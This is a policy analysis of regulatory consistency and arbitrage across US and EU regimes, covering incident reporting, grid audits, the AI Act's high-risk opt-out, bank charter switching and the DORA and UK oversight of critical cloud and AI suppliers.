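The main means of harmonising the rules is now the pending rule in the last row of the table, which a 2022 law requires CISA to write. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Cairncross, the National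 Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

The 2022 law excuses a firm from reporting to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another agency on a similar timetable and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Unless other agencies make these agreements, the rule meant to harmonise reporting would add a requirement instead of reducing the number of reports.

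Some of the differences are also worth keeping. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that anyone harmonising the rules must first tie reporting to the public purposes it serves. A grid operator has to warn others within the hour because an attacker may already be moving to the next utility, while investors can wait four days for a more reliable account. Agencies could use the same definitions, starting points and even the same form for all their rules, but keep different deadlines.

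### Six regions and one grid standard

The power grid has a single set of cybersecurity standards, but NERC delegates most of the inspections to six regional bodies. A company with power lines in two regions could face two audit teams that interpret the same requirement differently.

NERC uses several methods to keep its six regions consistent. Auditors in all six work from the same worksheets, which list the evidence to request for each requirement. A company that operates in several regions can ask for one of them to lead its oversight on behalf of the others. Companies can also report inconsistent treatment to NERC, anonymously or not. NERC then records the issue, investigates whether the regions differ and publishes the outcome. If they do differ, it can issue guidance, retrain auditors or propose a change to the standard.

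The complaints procedure costs little to run and finds problems that headquarters would not think to look for. But complaints come mainly from companies whose region reads a requirement more strictly than its neighbours, because companies that benefit from a relaxed reading have no reason to complain. If NERC learned about inconsistency only from complaints, its corrections would tend to push strict regions towards leniency. The bank rotation detected leniency and strictness equally well because it didn't depend on complaints. NERC could get some of the same benefit by having a second region re-audit a random sample of companies.

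### Whose reading the courts accept

Guidance and training cannot settle a disagreement if the firm goes to court. In the United States, how a court resolves it depends on the kind of text in dispute.

*Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991) was a dispute over the meaning of a workplace safety regulation. Congress had split the work between the Labor Department, which writes and enforces the standards, and an independent commission, which hears employers' appeals. The department cited a steel company for giving coke-oven workers loose-fitting respirators, but the commission read the regulation differently and threw out the citation. The Supreme Court held that if both readings are reasonable, judges should follow the department's, reasoning that Congress had given the department the power to write the rules and that an enforcer sees far more cases than a body that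 hears only the contested ones.

When a classifier writes a regulation and another agency enforces it, the usual reasons for deferring to an agency's interpretation favor different agencies, because the classifier wrote the text but the enforcer has experience applying it. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by stating whose interpretation counts. Courts have also become more reluctant to defer to agencies on their own regulations since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), which limits deference to texts that remain ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation.

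In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. The ruling changed less for statutes that several agencies administer. Courts had often refused to defer on those already, partly because each agency could have claimed deference for a different reading.

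Judges should eventually settle on one reading of a shared law, but this takes years, and appeals courts in different parts of the country can disagree until the Supreme Court steps in. The ruling leaves lawmakers a faster route, which is to expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Judges still respect such a statute as long as the agency stays within that power. If Congress required safeguards for "dangerous" models and left five agencies to enforce the law, judges would decide what "dangerous" means. If it instead required safeguards for every model that a named agency determines to be dangerous, judges would mostly check whether the agency had followed the law and reasoned properly.

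The EU is in a similar position for a different reason. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act in a way that binds every member state. It usually does so when a national judge refers a question to it, and it normally takes more than a year to answer.

### Two thousand European authorities

The AI Act could have a very large number of enforcers. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, and warns that each could interpret the Act differently.

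The larger figure probably overstates the problem. It seems to include every body that already checks products under EU law, from cosmetics to fertilisers. The examples in CMS's analysis include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, which may never open an AI case. The figure also seems inconsistent with how few member states had finished designating their authorities by June 2026. Still, a few hundred active authorities would be enough to produce conflicting readings.

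Member states differ in how far they centralise enforcement. Spain's draft law is fairly centralised, giving its AI supervision agency responsibility for most of the banned practices, the transparency duties and five of the eight areas on the high-risk list, including education and employment. Italy has made its national cybersecurity agency the main authority but left finance to the central bank and the securities and insurance regulators. Germany's draft law gives the leading role to the Federal Network Agency, the telecommunications and energy regulator, which would work alongside many existing product authorities. Ireland, with 15 bodies, is close to the federated end of the range.

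A centralised country can treat a bank's recruitment software and a supermarket's alike, because one team handles both. A federated country may split them between two regulators. But federated regulators often have close counterparts abroad. Medical device authorities across Europe already meet and exchange cases, so they may find it easier to agree with one another than with their own country's labour inspectorate. Neither model removes the main cause of leniency in the bank study, because an authority may still hesitate to act against a large local employer when unemployment is high.

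The AI Act created a European AI Board to bring the authorities closer together. It has one representative from each member state, and one of its subgroups brings together the market surveillance authorities. The Board can advise the Commission, issue opinions and recommendations, and encourage common practices. It can't decide a case or overrule a national authority. The equivalent body in data protection, the European Data Protection Board, can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree. (Under the AI Act the Commission has that role, if someone formally objects to a national measure.)

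### Could Europe rate an AI system once for everyone?

The Board cannot do for AI systems what the banking agencies do for loans, because no authority has to accept its opinion. But under the AI Act, if one national authority takes action against a dangerous system and nobody objects within three months, the other authorities must take appropriate measures too. The same procedure can apply when an authority finds that a provider has wrongly classed its system as not high-risk and the provider fails to correct the problem. A decision to leave a system alone does not bind the other authorities, so a provider that satisfies the Dutch authority may still have to satisfy the Portuguese one.

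Authorities could build a voluntary version of the loan programme on top of this. For example, one authority would lead the review of recruitment software sold in many countries, with colleagues from other countries on the team, and the Board would recommend that all the authorities adopt the result. It would be hard to meet the conditions that make shared loans easy to grade.

A loan contract rarely changes, but a developer may update an AI system every week, and the system's class can differ from one customer to the next. A shared rating would therefore have to specify the version and intended purpose it covers, and lapse after a significant change to either.

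**Shared evidence.** The provider could fill the agent bank's role, since it already has to keep technical documentation for a high-risk system. Authorities would need the right to share that documentation with one another without exposing trade secrets. Like the loan programme, they would also miss anything that nobody reports.

"High-risk" or "not high-risk" is a simple scale, and the Commission's guidelines should help authorities apply it alike. Agreeing on whether a high-risk system is accurate enough is much harder. A program that ranks German job applications well might rank Greek ones badly, so national authorities would have good reason to repeat some of the tests even if they all accepted the classification.

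General-purpose models come closest to meeting these conditions, and the AI Office already oversees them for the whole EU. National authorities will oversee most high-risk systems, and at first they won't know much about how differently they apply the classification.

The authorities could find out whether they classify AI systems alike before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Without a new law, the Board could send the same 20 anonymised case files to one authority in each of the 27 member states and compare the 540 classifications. This would show which parts of the classification test the authorities disagree on and whether some are consistently lenient. It would not show the effect of local pressure, since nobody's job depends on an anonymous file, so the Board would still have to compare the authorities' real decisions later.

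## Stopping firms from choosing their regulator or their risk class

Differences between enforcers do more harm when firms can choose their enforcer. Firms can also keep the same enforcer but move a product into a lower risk class, for example by rewriting its description. Both moves have costs and benefits for the firm, so it is possible to work out what would deter them.

### When the move pays

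A firm that cares only about money will move to a lighter regulator or class if

*compliance cost saved > cost of switching + (chance of detection × penalty)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm would save €400,000 in compliance costs and spend €50,000 on lawyers and new paperwork, gaining €350,000 before any penalty. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must be €350,000 ÷ 0.05, or €7 million, to cancel the expected gain. Doubling the detection rate to 10% halves the necessary penalty to €3.5 million. If the law capped the penalty at €3.5 million, the firm would still expect to gain €175,000 at 5% detection, but nothing at 10%.

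A firm that gets caught usually still has to comply. If it then pays the full €400,000 cost of complying, the penalty needed at 5% detection falls slightly, to €6.6 million. The need to prove intent has a larger effect. If the authority can prove intent in only half the cases it detects, the penalty in the simple calculation has to double to €14 million. Few legislatures allow fines of 35 times the cost of complying, so improving detection is often more realistic.

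Many ways of switching regulator or risk class are legal, so the expected penalty is zero. To deter these switches, lawmakers have to make switching harder or reduce the difference between the two regulators or classes.

### Countrywide and the thrift regulator

American banks could legally switch regulators by changing their charter, or licence. Until early 2007, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the bank owned by Countrywide Financial, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. On 12 March 2007 the bank became a thrift, an institution that concentrates on home loans, and the Office of Thrift Supervision took over supervision of both. Countrywide said it switched for efficiency, since it would have one primary regulator, according to National Mortgage News.

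A Washington Post investigation, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), reported that Countrywide had felt under pressure from its regulators and that the thrift agency promised it more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending. The agency's deputy director, Scott Polakoff, denied offering softer oversight and said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect it.

The agency had a financial motive to attract large firms because it was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide's fees would cover about 5% of its budget. Washington Mutual, its largest thrift, paid another 12% to 15% (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010). ProPublica reported that the agency's officials called the firms "customers". The agency cut a quarter of its 1,200 staff between 2001 and 2004, while the assets it supervised grew by half.

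In 2008 the government seized three of the agency's largest thrifts, including Washington Mutual, and Countrywide had to sell itself to avoid failure. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summarises a Senate staff investigation, which concluded that the agency had long promoted the interests of the firms it regulated. But the switch can't explain most of Countrywide's losses, because the company had made many of its worst loans before March 2007. The case is better evidence that a lender could escape pressure from its supervisors by changing its licence, at little cost and with no risk of a penalty.

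The insurer AIG brought its parent company under the same agency's supervision by buying a small savings and loan association. The association had assets of $1.1 billion in 2010, roughly a thousandth of what the whole group had held before the crisis. In January 2007 European regulators also accepted the agency as supervisor of AIG's overseas operations, according to ProPublica. A firm benefits more from a lenient regulator when other countries accept that regulator's supervision in place of their own.

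The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG had engaged in regulatory arbitrage, partly by "selecting a weak federal regulator" (Insurance Journal, 2011). The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) said that AIG's derivatives unit was operating long before the agency became AIG's supervisor in 2000. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that AIG chose the agency in order to start that business, but it does not excuse the supervision that followed. According to the commission, the agency told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in August 2008, a month before AIG's rescue, that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash, and the New York Fed disagreed.

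Congress abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the OCC had to absorb its operations by July 2011, HousingWire reported. This removed the weakest regulator firms could choose but did not by itself give AIG a new supervisor. In July 2012 AIG had been without a consolidated banking regulator for more than two years, according to *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by SIGTARP, the bailout programme's inspector general. The Federal Reserve took over only after the stability council designated AIG in 2013.

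### Do banks get better grades after they switch?

Critics picked out Countrywide and AIG after a disaster, so a fairer test is whether banks in general receive better grades when they change regulators. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) covers examinations of small and medium-sized commercial banks between 1993 and 2012. Among national banks with a grade of 3, where 1 is best and 5 worst, about a third of those that kept their licence got a better grade at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched to a state licence. For state banks, the shares were about a third of those that kept their licence and half of those that switched.

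That comparison alone proves little, because regulators are supposed to reject weak applicants, so the banks that switch may be healthier. Rezende therefore used a reason to switch that was unrelated to a bank's health, the fees that regulators charge. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank reaches $50 million in assets, so a bank just above that size has a reason to leave that a slightly smaller bank doesn't. Rezende calculated what each regulator would charge if banks differed only in size, and used the differences to predict which banks would switch.

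On this calculation, switching raised a bank's chance of a good grade (1 or 2) to almost 100%, compared with about 88% among banks that stayed. Grades improved whether banks moved to state or federal licences. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, but this would explain only the improvement among banks that moved to state licences. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same grade, which suggests that their new grades were too generous.

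Rezende had the states' fee schedules only for 2013 and applied them to all 20 years. The study also left out banks with more than $500 million in assets, so its results may not apply to a lender as large as Countrywide. The results are still the best evidence that regulators treat newcomers more leniently than the banks they already supervise.

A new regulator may be lenient without intending to be. Vineyard Bank moved to a national licence in 2006 with a grade of 2, and an OCC official later said the agency hadn't known about measures the previous regulators had taken against the bank. Silverton Bank also kept a grade of 2 when it moved in 2007. Its new regulator did not carry out a full examination until June 2008, 17 months after the last one, and then gave it a 5. Both banks failed in 2009. Colonial Bank's move looks more calculated, because it left the OCC in 2008 while the OCC was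 preparing to downgrade it. It failed the following year.

In 2009 the regulators agreed that a bank should keep its existing grade after switching regulators, and that they should reject applicants facing serious enforcement action. These rules work whether the leniency is deliberate or accidental. Dodd-Frank later added more conditions for changing licence.

Some economists defend letting firms choose their regulator, because a regulator that can lose firms to a rival has a reason not to be slow or needlessly strict. A 2002 working paper from the OCC weighed this view against the fear of a "competition in laxity" and noted that there was little evidence for either. The argument for choice is strongest when the firm bears the losses from bad supervision. When a bank fails, much of the loss falls on the deposit insurer, borrowers and other banks, so a bank may leave a regulator that protects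 these parties well.

A current dispute shows how hard it is to tell regulatory overreach from consumer protection. In 2023, Colorado passed a law to apply its interest-rate caps to loans that state-licensed banks elsewhere make to its residents. A consultant told Bank Director that this gives consumer lenders a strong incentive to prefer a national licence. A lender who thinks the cap stops people from getting credit will call switching to a national licence a healthy check on Colorado, while someone who thinks the cap protects borrowers will call it arbitrage, since the borrower pays the same high rate.

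### Staying outside the federal grid rules

Texas utilities arranged their physical network to avoid a regulator. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the federal government authority over wholesale electricity trade between states, so the main Texas utilities avoided sending power across the state line. In May 1976 a utility group that wanted to operate across state lines sent power from Texas to Oklahoma for a few hours. Other Texas utilities cut their connections with it the same day to avoid coming under federal control. The state's grid still has only small links to the rest of the country, and federal orders allow these links without bringing the Texas market under federal price regulation.

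Because the Texas grid is largely separate, ERCOT could import only about 1,200 megawatts during the storm of February 2021, a small fraction of the shortage. Larger links would not have closed the whole gap, because neighbouring grids were also short of power. Despite the separation, ERCOT and its utilities must follow NERC's cybersecurity standards, because a 2005 law gave FERC authority over grid reliability, including in Texas. Congress based these duties on a company's role in the grid rather than on interstate trade, so keeping electricity inside Texas no longer avoided them.

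Size thresholds give firms an easier way to avoid regulation. Until recently, a solar or wind farm, which consists of many small units, generally had to register with NERC only if its capacity exceeded 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts) and it connected at 100 kilovolts or more. For a single conventional generator, the capacity threshold was 20 megavolt-amperes. A 70-megawatt solar farm could therefore avoid reliability standards that applied to a 25-megawatt gas turbine.

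There is good evidence that developers size projects to stay just below regulatory thresholds. Florida requires a longer approval process for solar plants of 75 megawatts or more, and the utility Florida Power & Light has built dozens of 74.5-megawatt plants. British developers built many 49.9-megawatt solar farms, just below the 50 megawatts at which a national planning process began. The evidence for the federal reliability threshold is weaker, because a plant just under 75 megawatts might be that size because of a state law, the available land or the capacity of the local power line.

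Regulators acted mainly because small plants can fail together. During a Californian wildfire in August 2016, faults on power lines caused nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power to disconnect. FERC told NERC in 2022 to register more of these plants, and approved new criteria in 2024. Solar, wind and battery plants must now register if they have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. Existing plants have until May 2026. To avoid registration, a developer must now give up almost three-quarters of the capacity that the old threshold allowed. Splitting the plant between two companies doesn't help if both halves share a grid connection, because NERC counts their combined capacity.

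### New labels and new addresses

The FCC's ban on certain Chinese equipment gives manufacturers and importers a reason to relabel it. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with fraud for allegedly selling Chinese-made security equipment to the US military and other customers as American-made. Anzu Robotics, a Texas company, is a more ambiguous case because it openly sells drones based on technology it licensed from DJI. The new brand does nothing about any danger in DJI's design, but an American seller with American servers may reduce the risk of Chinese access to the drone's data.

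The FCC therefore looks at who made the equipment, regardless of brand. Applicants must certify that their equipment is not covered, and since 2025 the FCC has also refused new devices that contain certain covered components. The 2024 law behind the DJI listing extends to firms that license DJI's technology. These rules raise the chance of detection because an inspector can examine a device's chips and software, but someone has to buy the device and open it first.

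Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country of a company's "main establishment" leads most cross-border cases, so a company can change its regulator by moving that establishment to another country. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, though some chose Ireland for its taxes and language long before the GDPR. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million, arguing that it could act because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions and so could not be its main establishment. The next day, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data.

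People disagree about whether the Irish authority was more lenient. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 after the European Data Protection Board overruled parts of its draft. But it has since imposed some of the largest fines under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion on Meta, though the Board had to order that fine. Firms gain less from choosing their lead authority if a board can overrule it.

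NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also uses main establishment to decide which country regulates cloud providers, online marketplaces and several other digital services. A company's main establishment is where it mainly takes its decisions about cyber risk. If that is unclear, it is where the company carries out its security operations or, if that is also unclear, where it has the most staff in the EU. This makes it harder for a company to choose its regulator, because moving a security team takes much longer than registering an office.

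### The opt-out from the high-risk class

Article 6(3) of the AI Act is the most obvious way out of the high-risk class. A system on the Annex III list can leave the class if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people can never use the exception.

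Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the conditions for exemption "must be interpreted narrowly". In an example from the guidelines, reported by Enzai, a company that sells AI compliance software, a program that sorts CVs into predefined categories may qualify, but not if it scores or ranks the candidates.

A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in the EU database and hand over the assessment if an authority asks for it. The European Union kept all three duties in its July 2026 amendments but shortened the registration form, so the provider no longer has to summarise why it considers the system low-risk or list the member states where it sells it. An inspector in Lisbon can still see which of the four conditions a provider claims, but cannot tell from the form whether the system is on sale in Portugal.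 The change saves each provider a little work but makes it harder for authorities in all 27 member states to detect wrongly claimed exceptions.

Article 80 sets out how an authority can challenge the provider's answer:

1. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk, it evaluates the system.
2. If it confirms the suspicion, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline, and informs the Commission and the other member states if the provider also sells the system elsewhere.
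3. It can fine a provider that misses the deadline.
4. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system in order to avoid the high-risk duties.

A provider that complies on time risks a fine only if the authority can show that it meant to avoid the duties. That intent will be hard to prove. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidance up to 2025 gives a method for calculating risk, so a provider can defend almost any careful-looking assessment as an honest mistake.

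The maximum fine also depends on the firm's size. Large companies face up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies, and the July amendments extended this to slightly larger firms, known as small mid-caps. If a firm saves €350,000 after switching costs (an invented figure), the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of a fine is at least the value in the last column.

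| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small firm) | €300,000 | No chance is high enough |
| €50 million (medium-sized firm) | €1.5 million | 23% |
| €150 million (small mid-cap) | €4.5 million | 8% |
| €1 billion (large firm) | €30 million | 1.2% |

Small firms may have lower compliance costs than this. An authority can take a system off the market, which could hurt a company with one product far more than a fine. Still, fines alone are unlikely to deter small providers, so authorities need to check their opt-outs more often or threaten to remove their products from sale.

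### Evidence from New York, and predictions for Europe

Nobody can yet document abuse of Article 6(3), because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. The closest evidence comes from New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers to publish a bias audit if software substantially assists or replaces their judgement in hiring. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that test. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports found audits posted by only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. They could not tell whether the others used no such software, had decided that the law did not cover them or had ignored it, because an employer that considers itself exempt need not tell anyone.

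The city also detected few breaches. State auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked and found at least 17 potential breaches, while the city had found one. If all 17 were real, the city's detection rate was about 6%, close to the figure in the invented example. The EU's rule should avoid part of this problem because it requires providers that use the Article 6(3) exception to register. But it doesn't cover providers that claim their product was never on the Annex III list.

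Most other accounts of avoidance under the AI Act are predictions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some firms will present a high-risk system, such as one for schools, as a general-purpose model, because the duties on models are lighter. It also predicts that developers of powerful models will "benchmark shop", choosing tests that make a model look less capable so that it avoids the systemic-risk class. Enzai reports that some companies had been moving towards splitting one high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts, but does not name them.

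The draft guidelines of May 2026 would already block some of these moves, because they treat a system split into parts as a single system and give a provider's marketing more weight than a disclaimer that contradicts it. Comparing the disclaimer with the marketing is also the easiest check, because an inspector can read a company's website without requesting anything from the company. Customers have reason to make the same comparison, since a company that relies on the disclaimer in its contract may be using a high-risk system.

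A sincere disclaimer still reduces a provider's legal duties. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally give the customer technical documents and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may make such a change. The customer then has to meet the high-risk duties without information that only the original provider has. Providers therefore have an incentive to add the disclaimer to every product, including those whose customers are likely to ignore it.

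The July amendments also gave manufacturers a possible way to influence their risk class by changing the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, without a safety aspect, no longer qualifies, so a manufacturer might describe a component in those terms. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a lift's speed to save energy would be a safety component if a fault could injure the passengers, even if the manufacturer marketed it only as an energy-saving feature.

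Moving to a lenient EU state should help a provider less under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The Act has no general lead authority based on a company's main establishment, so a national authority can act against a system on its own market wherever the provider is based. To avoid a strict authority, the provider would have to give up its customers in that country. Moving could still help if other authorities left the case to the provider's home authority, which is likely to know the company best. Each member state also sets its own rules on fines within the Act's limits.

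Firms can also change enforcer through their choice of model. The AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. Under the original Act, this applied only when the same provider had developed both, so a group might have avoided the AI Office by putting its model and its product in separate subsidiaries. The July amendments prevented this by treating the whole group as one provider. A developer could still change enforcer by building its product on another company's model, but few would pay a competitor and rebuild their product just to avoid the AI Office.

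## Supervising one supplier that thousands of regulated firms depend on

Companies that build on another company's model, or run on its computers, depend on a supplier their own regulator may have no power over. Banks were early to face this problem, as they moved payments, customer records and trading systems onto computers rented from cloud companies. A bank's supervisor could read the contract and insist on a backup plan, but it couldn't inspect the cloud company. It also couldn't see the contracts of banks in other countries, so nobody knew how many banks would stop working if one supplier failed.

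### How safe choices add up to a shared risk

Suppose 1,000 banks run their own computers, and each has a 1% chance of a serious outage each year. On average, ten banks would have one each year, and more than 30 in a year would be extremely unlikely. If all the banks move to one cloud company that is five times as reliable, each bank's risk falls to 0.2%, which gives its supervisor good reason to approve the move. The average number of outages also falls, from ten a year to two. But an outage would now hit all 1,000 banks at once, about once every 500 years on average.

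When one bank goes down, its customers can use a card from another, and other banks can lend it money until it recovers. Neither remedy works if the other banks are down too. The example exaggerates the danger, because cloud companies run separate data centres that rarely fail together and banks don't all use the same company. Still, a supervisor who looks at one bank at a time will see only that each bank has become more reliable.

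The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability "in the absence of greater direct regulatory oversight", according to HM Treasury (2024). In the EU, outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the new rules, as Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Even a small software company with one client counts as an outside supplier, so the figure confirms that suppliers matter but not that banks fail together.

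AI makes this dependence greater. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44% of the model providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35% two years earlier, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The total number of highly important systems also grew, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by more than half. Among respondents, 24% reported deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

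A shared model can also do harm without an outage. European Central Bank (ECB) research found that institutions using the same AI technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, the same flaw could lead one bank to misjudge loans and another to miss fraud.

### From firms' registers to a list of 19

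The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to about 22,000 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses. Each must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark those that support a critical or important function, such as making payments. For these functions it must also record significant subcontractors, so the register can include suppliers the firm has no contract with.

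National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Supervisors had until the end of April 2025 to submit the first round. The authorities then combined the registers, which gave them a view of the shared dependence that no bank's supervisor had.

They judge each supplier on four criteria:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services
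- how important its financial customers are
- how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

A 2024 Commission regulation adds numerical thresholds for a first screening, such as whether a supplier serves a tenth of the firms in one category, or firms that hold a tenth of that category's assets. The authorities then look more closely at the suppliers that meet the thresholds. A supplier has six weeks to object before the authorities decide.

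The authorities published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. This was about ten months after the law began to apply, which is quick by the standards of the American stability council. The process was quick partly because the authorities had data from the customers before they approached the suppliers, and partly because they did not have to predict that a supplier would fail, the point on which MetLife won its case.

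The registers are least reliable where firms know little about the AI they use. A bank that buys a customer-service program may not know which company's model answers the questions, or may not treat the program as part of a critical function. Staff may also use an AI tool that nobody has entered in the register. The authorities have to update the list every year, but banks are adopting AI so fast that annual data can still be well out of date.

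### What the lead overseer can do

Each designated supplier has one of the three EU authorities as its lead overseer. The role goes to the authority whose firms hold the most assets among the supplier's customers, so a supplier cannot pick a lenient authority by moving its headquarters. Suppliers pay fees for their own supervision but, unlike the American thrifts, cannot switch supervisors.

The lead overseer can demand documents, investigate and inspect premises, with a team that includes staff from national supervisors. It can then issue recommendations, for example on security measures or on the use of subcontractors. A supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its progress risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. One per cent of daily turnover over half a year comes to about 0.5% of annual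 turnover:

*€100 billion a year ÷ 365 × 1% ≈ €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months*

The AI Act's maximum fine for a general-purpose model provider is six times as high, at 3%. The smaller penalty's more serious limit is that a supplier can incur it for refusing to provide information, but not for declining to follow a recommendation.

The overseer also has less power outside the EU. A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms must stop using it. But the overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though some EU subsidiaries are on the list.

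### Who can make the supplier comply

If a supplier rejects a recommendation, the lead overseer has to rely on the supervisors of the supplier's customers. The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities supervise most other firms.

1. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or to explain why it won't.
2. If it does not reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer makes that public.
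3. Supervisors tell the financial firms they oversee about the risk, and the firms must take it into account.
4. If a firm does too little, its supervisor warns it that an order may follow.
5. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the firm to suspend the service, in whole or in part, until the supplier has dealt with the risk. If necessary, it can order the firm to end the contract.

The final order binds the bank, although the supplier caused the problem. Suppose a cloud company refuses to fix a weakness, and one country's supervisor orders that country's banks to stop using it. If those banks provide 3% of the company's European finance revenue, the company loses that 3%. The banks bear the whole cost of moving, which may take years, while their foreign competitors keep the service. Each supervisor therefore has a reason to wait for the others. If they all act together, the company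 faces a loss it can't ignore, but every bank has to move at once, which could cause the kind of disruption DORA is meant to prevent.

The lead overseer can try to coordinate the supervisors by sending them an opinion, but it is neither binding nor public. The supervisors share one classification and one set of findings, much as US supervisors do with shared loans, but each decides separately how to act on them.

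The threat is credible because a supervisor can suspend only part of a service, for instance by stopping banks from putting anything new on it. This slows the supplier's growth with little disruption to the banks. Large suppliers also want to keep their financial customers and avoid a public notice that they ignored a security warning. For these reasons, suppliers will probably follow most recommendations. But recommendations are weakest against a supplier that is certain its customers can't leave, which is the kind of supplier the regime exists to supervise. No public case seems to have tested the last step yet.

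### The British alternative

The United Kingdom gave its regulators power over the supplier itself. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury designates a supplier as a "critical third party", usually on the regulators' recommendation. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee it jointly. They can write rules for the supplier, direct it to do or stop doing something, and publicly censure it.

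| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Who oversees | One lead overseer for each supplier | Three regulators jointly |
| Power over how the supplier runs its service | Recommendations | Binding rules and directions |
| Financial penalty | Up to 1% of average daily turnover per day, for six months | None |
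| Last resort | Supervisors order financial firms to stop using the service | Regulators bar the supplier from serving financial firms |

A British regulator therefore doesn't need a bank's help to get a weakness fixed. Its last resort, banning a major cloud company, would hurt the banks too, as the European one would, but it can give many smaller orders first.

The British regime was much slower to classify any supplier. Its rules took effect in January 2025, and MLex later ran the headline *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms designated*. The Treasury designated its first four suppliers, units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, from 13 July 2026, three years after the law. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

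Part of the delay may come from a lack of data. British firms start regular reporting on their suppliers only in 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), so the Treasury had no equivalent of the EU's registers. Having a minister classify the suppliers may also have added to the delay, because eight of the nine belong to American groups and a minister, unlike a financial supervisor, has to consider trade relations. Nothing in the public record establishes that this slowed the Treasury down, but the law sets no deadline that would have prevented such a delay.

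The regulators are also still deciding how suppliers should pay for their supervision. Their consultation runs until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

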